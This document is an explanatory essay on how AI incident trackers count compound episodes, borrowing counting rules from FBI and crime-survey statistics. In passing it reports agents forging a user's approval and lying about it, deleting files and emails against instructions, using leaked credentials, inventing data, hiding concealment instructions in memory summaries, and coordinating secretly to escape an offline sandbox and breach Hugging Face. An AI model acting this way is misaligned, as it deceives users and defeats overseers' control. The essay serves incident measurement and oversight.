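# Counting AI misbehaviour when one episode involves several failures

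## Why one episode can be counted as one event or as several

Several organisations keep public tallies of cases in which AI systems have caused harm or acted against their users' wishes. Journalists and policymakers use the totals to judge how often AI goes wrong and whether the problem is getting worse. But each total depends on what the organisation counts as one event, which is hard to decide when the system is an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often with access to files, accounts and other software, so it can do several wrong things during one task.

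*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation, describes one such case, found through a post on X. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was working on a user's website when it generated a message approving the site's deployment. The message was worded as if the user had written it and ended with "Please deploy". Claude then deployed the site and deleted files in the process. When the user confronted it, Claude claimed that the approval had come from the user.

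Counting cases would add one for this episode. Counting wrong acts could add four: the forged approval, the unauthorised deployment, the deletion and the false statement afterwards. It could also add three, since the deletion was part of the deployment and arguably isn't a separate act. Counting posts would add one, but only because the case is linked to a single post, and the same conduct would have added fifty if fifty people had posted about it.

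A counting unit is whatever adds one to the total. It can be a report, an incident, a failure, an affected party or a run (one execution of a task by an agent). People use "incident" loosely for most of these, so the terms need defining. An episode is a connected stretch of conduct by an AI system or a coordinated group of AI systems, whether or not anyone records it. A tracker is any body or database that collects and counts AI incidents. An incident is an episode as entered in a tracker, with one record and one identifier. A report is one account of an episode, such as a post, an article or a company disclosure. A failure type is a category of wrong conduct, such as unauthorised deletion, getting round a restriction or making a false statement to the user. A compound episode is one with failures of two or more types.

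Many of these counts are meant to measure misalignment, covertness or scheming. Misalignment is conduct or aims that differ from what the user, developer or deployer intended. An AI system is covert when it hides its actions, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The fake-approval episode seems to involve both misalignment and covertness, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues list it among their examples of misalignment.

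Compound episodes are not rare. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and for deception, and 25 of the cases involve both. The share among all agent failures may well be lower, because METR selected for deliberate misconduct, but these are the cases that people worried about misalignment most want to count.

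### The main trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public and groups reports, many of them news stories, under numbered incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for March 2026 of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, about four reports per incident. A single incident can also cover several events. Incident 1828 covers three, in which agents run by the safety-testing company Trajectory Labs interacted with the staff and website of the research group Epoch AI.

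Most incidents in the AIID have little to do with misalignment. They include romance scams that used voice cloning and an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) put 11 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and 27 in the group for scams and impersonation.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a similar collection that its curators compile by hand from public sources. It includes controversies as well as incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two databases' entries with "agent" in the title. AIAAIC had 20 and the AIID had 16, and only six appeared in both. That's a small sample, but it suggests that each database lacks many of the cases in the other.

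The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger, largely automatic tracker, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software collects news articles and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the bar for a hazard is low. For example, one entry from 2 December 2026 concerns Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction.

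The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AIID. It uses a large language model to sort the reported incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. For some of these classifications, the model must choose one category even when several fit. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) leaves scoring several categories at once to future work.

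CLTR's method starts from social media instead of news because journalists tend not to cover technical failures in which nobody dies. For the 2026 paper, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger one scored those for evidence of scheming on a nine-point scale. Of these, 895 scored five or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

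CLTR also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. It too relies on what users post on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory logged 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. News outlets in several countries covered the increase, including IT之家 in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The OECD's software picked up the coverage and created one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so the Observatory's 306 incidents became a single record in the OECD's tracker.

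*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the six that limits itself to agents and similar autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the other incident databases. They found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. Many of these records are not misbehaviour in the ordinary sense. Only 184 involved consequences for a real person or organisation, and most of the others are vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do.

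| Tracker | What adds one to the total | Latest size | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, with all its reports attached | Newest identifier 1828, mid-November 2026 (not an exact total) | AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | 2,249 on 17 June 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard, built from a group of news articles | About 19,565 in early December 2026 | OECD |
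| MIT tracker | An AIID incident, classified again | 1,600 in November 2026 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| Loss of Control Observatory | An incident drawn from users' posts | 1,664 for 2026, as of late August | IT之家 |
| Agent Incident Registry | A record of one event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 in September 2026 | Kumar and colleagues |

The OECD's total is about forty times the Registry's, but the difference doesn't support any conclusion about AI because the two trackers differ in subject, sources and counting unit. There is also no standard that would make the trackers count incidents the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsolved questions when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

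### What crime statistics offer

Police statisticians faced this problem long before anyone counted AI incidents. Since 1930, the FBI has published national crime figures compiled from reports from police agencies across the United States (Hanson, 2021, *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*). One episode often involves several offences. For example, a burglar who finds somebody at home may assault them, and the law treats the burglary and the assault as separate offences. Each agency had to decide how to fit such an episode onto a paper form, and the national total made sense only if they all decided the same way.

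Three ideas from that work apply to AI.

The first national system, the Summary Reporting System (SRS), collected monthly totals under a hierarchy rule. With a few exceptions, police reported only the most serious offence in an incident, so an incident involving an aggravated assault and a burglary reached the FBI as one assault. Hanson thinks the limits of paper records probably explain the rule, which led to an undercount of the lesser offences.

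The National Incident-Based Reporting System, or NIBRS, dropped the rule and lets police list up to ten offences for each incident, so an analyst can count either incidents or offences from the same records. Agencies could use it from the late 1980s, but the FBI did not retire the SRS until January 2021.

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that happened but never entered the official count, for instance because the victim told nobody. No rule for sorting police records can recover them, so the United States also runs a survey that asks people directly about crimes they have suffered.

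A hierarchy rule would reduce the fake-approval episode to one entry, perhaps for the deleted files, and the forged approval would not appear in the statistics. A NIBRS-style record would keep all three or four failures under one identifier. The dark figure also makes deception hard to count, because a user who had believed Claude's account of where the approval came from might have had nothing to post.

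The comparison is limited because American police had a list of offences and an agreed, if crude, order of seriousness, while AI trackers share neither. Reasonable people could disagree about whether forging an approval is worse than deleting files.

### What a count is for

No single total of AI misbehaviour serves every purpose people have for counting it. Those purposes include warning of new kinds of failure, comparing systems, tracking trends, and estimating how common misbehaviour is.

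When the purpose of counting is to warn people, the total hardly matters, because one credible case is enough to show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use their examples this way. Speed and detail matter more. They argue that an emergency response might need information within hours or even minutes, while existing databases can take weeks or months to add a case. Records also need to include the lesser failures in an episode, because the newest behaviour isn't always the most harmful. Agents had deleted files before, so an agent forging its user's consent is more worth knowing about, even if the deletion did more damage.

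The choice of counting unit can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose one agent has ten bad episodes with three failures in each, and a rival has twenty episodes with one failure in each. The rival looks twice as bad if we count episodes (20 against 10), but better if we count failures (20 against 30). Both counts are correct, but neither gives a fair comparison unless we know how much people use each agent.

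Measuring a trend mostly requires keeping the counting rule and the search method the same, whichever rule is used, which is hard. In 2026, Atherton followed up stories about manipulated election media in Kosovo by working backwards through the local press, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the AIID. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Compound episodes can also make the trend depend on what is counted. If agents take on longer tasks and a typical bad episode comes to involve four failures instead of two, the number of failures doubles while the number of incidents stays flat.

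Estimating the frequency of misbehaviour is the most demanding use of a count, because it needs a denominator, such as the number of runs, and a numerator in the same unit. If ten of a hundred runs go wrong, with three failures each, there are thirty failures per hundred runs, but the agent misbehaved in only 10% of runs. A tracker built from public reports can't be used to calculate either rate, because it includes only the bad runs that somebody noticed and published, and the total number of runs is unknown. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot give failure rates. They note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which also merges several reports into one incident, carries a similar warning about estimating total frequency.

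## Deciding where one incident begins and ends

Anyone counting incidents first has to decide which acts belong to the same one. The fake-approval episode is easy, because one agent did everything during one job for one user. It's harder when an agent works for days on dozens of machines, or when hundreds of agents pass messages to one another, because either case could reasonably be counted as one incident or as hundreds.

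Existing definitions of an AI incident are little help in deciding where one incident ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues compare several, including the OECD's, which covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. That definition needs a rule for where a series stops, but it has none. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 define only the most serious incidents, by the harm or danger involved. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count the harm when one model hurts many people or goes wrong in many separate deployments, but leave the question open. American police, by contrast, have used a written rule for decades.

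### The police rule

The FBI's *National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2017) defines an incident as one or more offences committed by the same offender, or by a group acting in concert, at the same time and place.

"Same time and place" means the gaps in time and distance between the offences are insignificant. Normally the offences happen in one unbroken period, at one location or at adjoining ones. The FBI makes an exception for crimes that by their nature continue over time, as long as the police consider them a single criminal transaction. For example, it counts a bank programmer's embezzlement of $70,000 over 18 months as one incident.

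"Acting in concert" means that every offender commits or assists in every offence. The FBI illustrates this with two bar robberies. In the first, one robber begins to rape a victim. His partner tells him to stop, but is displaying a gun that keeps anyone from intervening. The FBI counts one incident with two offences because the partner assisted in the rape, even though he did not consent to it. In the second, one robber rapes a customer in the rest room without his partner's knowledge, and the FBI counts two incidents.

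The older SRS used the same test, known as separation of time and place. Under its hierarchy rule, the police reported two crimes only if time or place separated them, so wrongly treating two incidents as one could remove a crime from the national figures. In NIBRS, the same mistake changes the number of incidents but leaves the offences in the record.

The FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe a thief who snatches a purse in Nashville and passes forged cheques from it in Knoxville. Nashville's police report the theft, and Knoxville's police report a separate incident for each location where the thief passed a cheque. But under the FBI's "Hotel Rule", a burglar who breaks into several hotel rooms under one manager commits a single incident if the manager is the person most likely to call the police. The police enter the number of rooms in a separate field. For cases its examples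 don't cover, the FBI tells agencies to use their best judgement.

### Applying the rule to AI agents

By analogy with the Hotel Rule, it seems better to treat all the systems that one organisation runs as one place and to record the number of machines separately. If each machine counted as a place, a single intrusion would become dozens of incidents, because an agent can move between machines in seconds.

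Even then, one agent can reach several organisations during one job. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which compares theories from criminology with the AI incidents of 2026, describes a security exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the open internet. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Under the rule for forged cheques, this could count as 15 or more incidents, though a single agent was carrying out a single plan. Lemieux and Abouzeid also conclude that the physical sense of place doesn't transfer to AI incidents. Place is more useful for describing who was affected than for deciding how many incidents there were.

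An unbroken period of time is a poor test too, because agents often stop and resume. When an agent's working memory fills up, it may write a summary of its progress and continue from that. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances put instructions to conceal mistakes into these summaries, and the model often followed them afterwards, so the concealment continued across the break. An agent can also do two unrelated wrong things within a minute.

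The embezzlement example suggests that it's more useful to ask whether the later acts continue the earlier ones. It's risky to judge this by the agent's purpose. Developers may have a record of the agent's reasoning, but it isn't always a faithful account of why the agent acted. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mostly to how the exercises were set up, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the company later concluded that this reasoning was biased. It's safer to ask whether the later acts used something the earlier ones produced, such as a password, a file or a message, because logs can show that.

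The FBI's concept of offenders "acting in concert" can be applied to AI agents, even though awareness and consent are hard to establish for software. Under the FBI's rule, an offender whose actions assist in a crime is part of the incident even without consenting to it. The test for agents is therefore whether one agent's output helped another to misbehave.

Similar conduct isn't enough to treat several episodes as one incident, since copies of one model may make the same mistake independently. On three occasions between 25 May and 21 June 2026, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses after normal retrieval had failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid list these as three incidents, which is right unless the agents helped one another. The FBI's requirement that every offender take part in every offence is less suitable, because a large group of agents will rarely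 meet it.

### Boundaries that software already provides

A tracker might hope to avoid these judgements by using a boundary that is already in the logs.

A session, meaning one continuous exchange between a user and an agent, is easy to identify. But if each session counts as one incident, an agent that deletes files in the evening and lies about it in a new session the next morning has caused two incidents. A long session can also contain several unrelated jobs, and any failures in them would be counted as one incident.

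Treating each task as one incident works when one agent works for one user. It breaks down when agents with different tasks work together, or when several agents attempt the same task and each fails differently. Counting runs has similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review of its evaluations covered 141,006 runs and identified three incidents affecting three organisations. Those incidents involved six runs, so counting runs would have given six incidents instead of three.

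An agent instance is one running copy of a model, with its own working memory. One user's job can involve several instances, because agents can start sub-agents to do parts of the work. At Anthropic, an employee's agent started sub-agents, one of which deleted other jobs, probably by accident. It would be odd to file that deletion separately from the first agent's conduct.

If the coordinated group sets the boundary of an incident, sub-agents' actions and joint efforts are counted together. But someone has to establish which agents were in the group, and outsiders rarely can. Membership can also be partial, as when an agent reads the others' messages but does nothing, or helps with only a single step.

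Counting one incident per model version is the crudest approach. It would treat all the failures of a widely used model as one incident, however many users they affected, and would split a joint effort by two models into two. But the version matters when the same fault appears in many deployments, so a tracker should still record it.

### Lemieux and Abouzeid's five units

Instead of relying on one boundary, Lemieux and Abouzeid define five units:

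- An incident is one documented departure from a specified norm by one agent, or by one coordinated set of agents.
- An episode is a recurrence or continuation of that departure. They don't count episodes separately.
- A run is one execution of a task in an evaluation.
- A behavioural event is one action that they coded as part of an incident.
- A complex is a group of incidents with a common organisation, environment and chronology.

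Their "episode" is only a part of an incident, which is narrower than the sense defined earlier and used below.

The complex is useful because it lets a tracker keep related incidents together without merging them. Lemieux and Abouzeid's definition of an incident is harder to apply to compound episodes. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model looking for county earnings data used a leaked access key and still failed to get the data. It then gave nine invented values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Using the key and inventing the figures break different norms, so the definition seems to call for two incidents, but their table lists both in one row.

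Their total is also hard to reproduce. They report 18 incidents, but the rows of the table add up to at least 21 if every row without a stated number counts as one. They put the exact list in a supplementary inventory, so checking the total requires that inventory as well as the definitions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much counts of one case can differ. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the exercises were scored.

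Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the case at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

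Other sources add more units. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the number of Hugging Face servers where the agents ran their own code. The Institute for Security and Technology cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes OpenAI itself and a customer of the cloud company Modal among the affected organisations.

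| What adds one to the count | Count | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated group | 1 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Model | 2, one of which supplied about 95% of the agents | Wijk and colleagues |
| Affected organisation | At least 3 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face production server | 41 | Axios |
| Agent (or run) in the attack | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agent (or run) on the message board | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
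| Action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Message or file | More than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Entry on the message board | About 1.2 million | Wijk and colleagues |

The last two rows describe the same message board. Agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments to post it, so about 6,000 files account for the vast majority of the entries.

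The case is one complex in Lemieux and Abouzeid's units. They count the intrusion as one incident and the use of a message board during training as another. The number of sessions is unknown, and counting by task could give any total up to 898.

An incident's start and end dates also depend on which events are counted. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents during a training run. By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage, and OpenAI's repairs incidentally cleared the agents' message board. Agents in the restarted tests built a new one on 8 July. They attacked Hugging Face from 10 July and then went further into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The incident lasted a few days if it includes only the attack on Hugging Face, 11 days if it starts with the second message board, and nearly ten weeks if it starts with the first note.

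OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board, so the company's internal records don't settle the question. A company's incident numbers reflect what its staff understood at the time, and a tracker shouldn't copy them without checking.

A count of coordinated groups can stay the same when the reported number of agents changes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Six weeks later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had taken part instead of one or two. A tracker that counted agents would have had to add about 700 to its July total, while one that counted groups would have kept its single entry and updated the number of agents involved.

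The case also shows why the FBI's requirement that every offender take part in every offence doesn't suit agents. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, and some refused, calling it "clearly unethical". A strict reading would make the unauthorised communication one incident and the attack another. But Wijk and colleagues found that the attack resulted from the agents' joint work on the board, so separating the two would hide how the attack came about. It's better to record one incident and note which agents took part in which failure. NIBRS already allows this. In the first bar robbery, the police record connects one man to the victim through both offences and his partner only through the robbery.

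### One forbidden action, 400 times

People who run a tracker also have to decide how to count repeated misbehaviour by an agent. For example, an agent might be told not to query a certain database but query it 400 times in one night.

Crime surveys face the same problem with people who repeatedly suffer the same kind of crime. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks people aged 12 and over about crimes in the past six months. *Methods for Counting High-Frequency Repeat Victimizations in National Crime Victimization Survey* (Lauritsen, Owens and colleagues, 2012) explains that the interviewer records a "series" when someone reports six or more similar crimes in that period and can't describe each one in detail. The interviewer then notes how many there were and asks for details of only the most recent one. Many series involve violence by a partner, bullying at school, or assaults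 on people such as police officers and medical workers.

For years, the Bureau of Justice Statistics usually left series out of its annual estimates, and so undercounted crime. But victims' own counts of the incidents in a series were rough. They bunched at numbers such as 10, 12 and 20, which suggests that people were estimating, and a few were as high as 480 or 750. Some types of crime are so rare in the survey that a handful of such answers could change the national rate. In 2012, the Bureau decided to count the incidents in a series using the victim's figure, up to a maximum of ten. Including series raised the estimated level of violence considerably, but the trend stayed much the same.

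Lauritsen and colleagues also found signs that the rule had influenced the interviewers. Fewer people than expected had four or five crimes on record, and more had six. A victim of five crimes had to answer five sets of questions, at perhaps ten minutes each, while six crimes could be recorded as a series with only one set. Some interviewers may have rounded up to six to spare the victim. Tracker staff who must fill out a long form for every incident have a similar reason to lump incidents together.

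The Crime Survey for England and Wales used a cap of five. The Office for National Statistics (2016), which publishes the results, called this cap arbitrary and decided to replace it with the 98th percentile of incidents per victim, calculated for each type of crime over several years. For example, if 98% of the victims of a type of crime report 12 incidents or fewer, the cap is 12. The Office for National Statistics wanted to keep a cap because rates would otherwise fluctuate widely between years, but an independent review had found five too low for some crimes.

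Towers, Walby and Francis, in *Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, argued that any cap, even a higher one, biases the estimates. They wanted to count every reported crime and use three years of data to keep the figures stable, but the Office decided against combining years. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting*, the new cap did not change the long fall in crime since 1995 but made the trend in violence more volatile. Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds* describes research showing that the cap still leaves out enough repeated violence to reduce the count of serious domestic violence by 59% for women and 5% for men.

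Under NIBRS, the agent's 400 queries would be one incident, like the embezzlement. They would add ten to a total under the American survey's cap, and five under the old English one. A cap can make a large difference to a small tracker. If the tracker counts failures, and the month's other 100 incidents involve one failure each, the total is 500 without a cap, and a single agent accounts for 80% of it. With a cap of ten, the total is 110. If no agent gets stuck in a loop the following month and nothing else changes, the uncapped total falls by 80%.

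The 98th percentile would be hard to use for most trackers because they have too few cases. With 50 incidents of one type, the 98th percentile is roughly the second-highest value, so two runaway agents could set the cap.

There is also less need for a cap when the agent's log is complete. The American series rule exists for victims who can't tell the crimes apart, but a log lists each query with its time. The tracker can record all 400 and apply any cap only to the published totals, which deals with volatility without discarding information.

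Survey caps also apply to each victim rather than each offender. If the agent had sent 400 forbidden emails to 400 different people, each person would have one event to report, and no cap would apply. A tracker that borrows a cap from crime surveys therefore needs to record how many parties the agent affected as well as how often it acted.

### A boundary rule for trackers

A tracker could adopt the following rule. One incident covers all the connected wrong conduct of one agent, or of several agents that helped one another. An act is connected to an earlier one if it uses something the earlier act produced, conceals the earlier act, or is another attempt at the same thing. In practice:

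- Sub-agents and resumed sessions belong with the agent that started them.
- An agent joins a group when it supplies or uses something that furthers the wrong conduct. Being a copy of the same model isn't enough, and neither is reading a message.
- An unconnected failure is a new incident, even if it happens during the same task.
- If the records don't show whether two acts by the same agent are connected, the tracker treats them as connected when they fall within a fixed period, such as seven days.
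- Numbers of agents, machines, affected parties and repetitions go into their own fields.
- Incidents with a common cause stay separate but share a parent identifier, like the incidents in one of Lemieux and Abouzeid's complexes.

Under this rule, the fake-approval episode, the 400 queries, and the malicious package that 15 systems installed each count as one incident. The three attempts to probe data providers count as three. The Hugging Face attack is part of one incident that ran from 8 to 19 July. The activity that began in May is a separate incident because the July agents had to build a new message board, but the two share a parent identifier.

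Under this rule, the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents counts as part of one incident because the agents cooperated. If they had attacked independently, it would count as 700 incidents. The number of incidents could therefore fall as agents become better at cooperating, even if the danger grows. A tracker that uses this rule should publish the number of agents next to the number of incidents.

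It also depends on evidence that developers hold. Wijk and colleagues could link messages to the agents that wrote them because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They still relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they warn that those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. A tracker that works from news stories will often have to use the fixed period instead, although the choice of seven days is no less arbitrary than a cap of five.

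The rule doesn't account for connections created by training. If training rewards an agent for getting round a restriction, later agents may do the same without exchanging messages. OpenAI found that one training run used to produce the main model in the attack had reinforced attempts to search the environment for hidden files and evaluation code. The rule treats the later agents' actions as separate incidents, and they get a shared parent identifier only if somebody notices the common cause.

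Two careful people may still disagree about what counts as connected. Lemieux and Abouzeid each coded their incidents independently before resolving their differences. A tracker could have its staff do the same with a sample of its records and publish how often they drew the same boundary.

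## Merging reports of the same episode

A boundary rule defines which acts belong to one incident, but most trackers see only posts and articles about those acts, and have to work out which ones describe the same episode. This is harder when an episode involves several failures, because each reporter can pick a different one. For example, one person might post that Claude deleted a website's files, and another that Claude forged its user's approval. Both could be describing the fake-approval episode, but the posts might have little in common except the word "Claude".

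In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The agent also resubmitted its code under a different persona. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, some posts on X stressed the resubmission and others the hostile blog post. Their software counted the two groups of posts as separate incidents.

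### How CLTR merged its posts

CLTR's procedure for its 2026 paper had two filtering steps followed by three merging steps.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Collect posts from X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Discard posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Keep posts that score at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Group posts with similar wording | 809 clusters |
| Merge clusters that share a product and an action | 690 groups |
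| Review the larger groups | 698 incidents |

The first merging step compares wording. A language model had already summarised the AI's behaviour in each post in one or two sentences. Software turned each summary into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has one entry for every word and every pair of adjacent words in the whole collection, leaving out very common ones, which came to 17,983 entries. An entry is high if the term is frequent in that summary but rare in the others, so "matplotlib" carries more weight than "agent". The similarity of two summaries with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

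similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 0 if the summaries share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. For example, two summaries with 20 equally weighted terms each would have a similarity of 0.45 if they shared nine terms. The software put posts in one cluster if their average similarity was at least 0.45, which reduced 895 posts to 809 clusters.

The second merging step was meant to combine reports that describe the same incident in different words. The software searched each cluster for the names of 20 AI products and companies, and for actions such as deleting data, lying or bypassing a restriction. It merged two clusters if they shared both a product and an action, if all their posts fell within 60 days, and if their average similarity was at least 0.15. In the example with 20 terms, a similarity of 0.15 means only three shared terms. This step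 made 119 merges, more than the 86 posts that the first step had absorbed.

Most of the merging relied on fairly weak evidence. Claude has many users, and agents delete things often enough that two posts within two months about Claude deleting data may well concern different people. Requiring a shared action also causes problems for compound episodes. If one post mentions only a deletion and another mentions only the lie about it, they have no action in common and can be connected only through a third post that mentions both.

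The last step was a review of every group with three or more posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but in their list of software they give Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review raised the total by eight, to 698.

### Errors in both directions

The increase of eight is a net figure. Splitting two groups added nine incidents, and merging the two matplotlib groups removed one.

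The six posts about matplotlib all appeared within three days, so the 60-day window didn't keep them apart. None of the actions the software searched for covers attacking someone in a blog post, which may be why it failed to connect the two groups.

The software made the opposite mistake when it grouped together six posts about Claude deleting data, which came from six users with unrelated problems. One had lost the directory of a mobile app, another had lost a Downloads folder, and a third had a script that removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. The first and last posts were 67 days apart, despite the 60-day window, because the software applied the window only to pairs of clusters. If cluster A matches B, and B matches C, all three are grouped even when A and C are too far apart in time to match directly. The review split this group into six incidents.

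Software that relies on descriptions of what went wrong can easily overcount or undercount incidents. One episode with two failures looked like two incidents, and six with the same failure looked like one.

Another correction seems to have introduced an error. The review split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding platform with its own AI agent, into five incidents. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe two of the posts as being about the same deleted database and two others as being about the same wiped codebase. The fifth was a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. That makes two incidents, or three if the round-up counts as one, so the total of 698 is probably two or three too high.

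The review probably counted the two posts about the database as separate events because they were two months apart. But people can post about an episode long after it happened. Kumar and colleagues date what appears to be the same deletion to July 2025, about three months before CLTR's collection period began. The review was also inconsistent, since it grouped 11 posts about Claude erasing a home directory even though they spanned 90 days.

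These corrections barely affect the total, but a single viral episode affects it a lot. CLTR collected 112 posts about an agent that kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Merging removed 197 posts from CLTR's count, 111 of them about this episode. Without merging, the episode would have made up an eighth of the total and could have distorted CLTR's monthly trend.

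It's hard to tell how many errors remain. Nobody reviewed the groups of two posts, and the review of larger groups couldn't find duplicates that the software had left as single posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their scoring against human reviewers on 52 posts, but they describe only spot checks for the merging. They accept that the true number of incidents in their data could be slightly higher or lower.

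### How other trackers merge reports

Kumar and colleagues linked candidates for the Agent Incident Registry that had the same official identifier, the same source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or a similar title. There were only 602 candidates, so a curator could review every link, and merged 115 of them. Most of these clues don't depend on which failure a source emphasises, so they suit compound episodes better than CLTR's actions do. But the curator checked only the links that the clues suggested, so duplicates with no clue in common could still have been missed.

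The Registry gives a whole campaign one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves. If someone discloses a vulnerability and attackers later exploit it, the attacks get their own record only if they have a separate source and raise a separate question about real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that records with equal weight can therefore cover different numbers of affected people.

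Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors add a report to an existing incident only when it concerns the same event. Incidents have about four reports on average, but the number varies widely. The database's *OpenClaw* page shows one report for the deletion of Yue's emails, which had 112 posts in CLTR's data. The 2016 theft from the DAO, an investment fund run by software, has 24 reports. The number of reports measures attention more than seriousness, and it depends heavily on which sources a tracker searches.

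Reports also aren't independent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, which covers the matplotlib episode, has six reports, but Shambaugh wrote four of them. Another is a notice from the news site Ars Technica, which had retracted its story about the episode. The story had presented apparently AI-generated text as direct quotes from Shambaugh. The database's editors filed the false quotes as a separate incident, number 1392, with a cross-reference. This seems right, because the quotes came from another organisation's use of AI and didn't further the agent's conduct.

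The database also groups some separate episodes on purpose. It defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case, and lists it under the first one reported instead of giving it its own number. The idea comes from *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). Under this definition, the six deletions by Claude could arguably be one incident with five variants, which is close to the result that CLTR corrected as an error. Grouping variants is reasonable for a catalogue of distinct problems, but it's a poor basis for counting how often they happen unless the tracker also publishes the number of variants.

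According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry does the first round of grouping for the monitor. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards and write a summary of each. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

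Articles can join an event for only four days after Event Registry first detects it. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, so the four-day limit probably splits single incidents across several entries. Compound episodes seem especially likely to be split because their failures may come to light one at a time. A deletion might make the news immediately, while the agent's lie about it might emerge only after an investigation.

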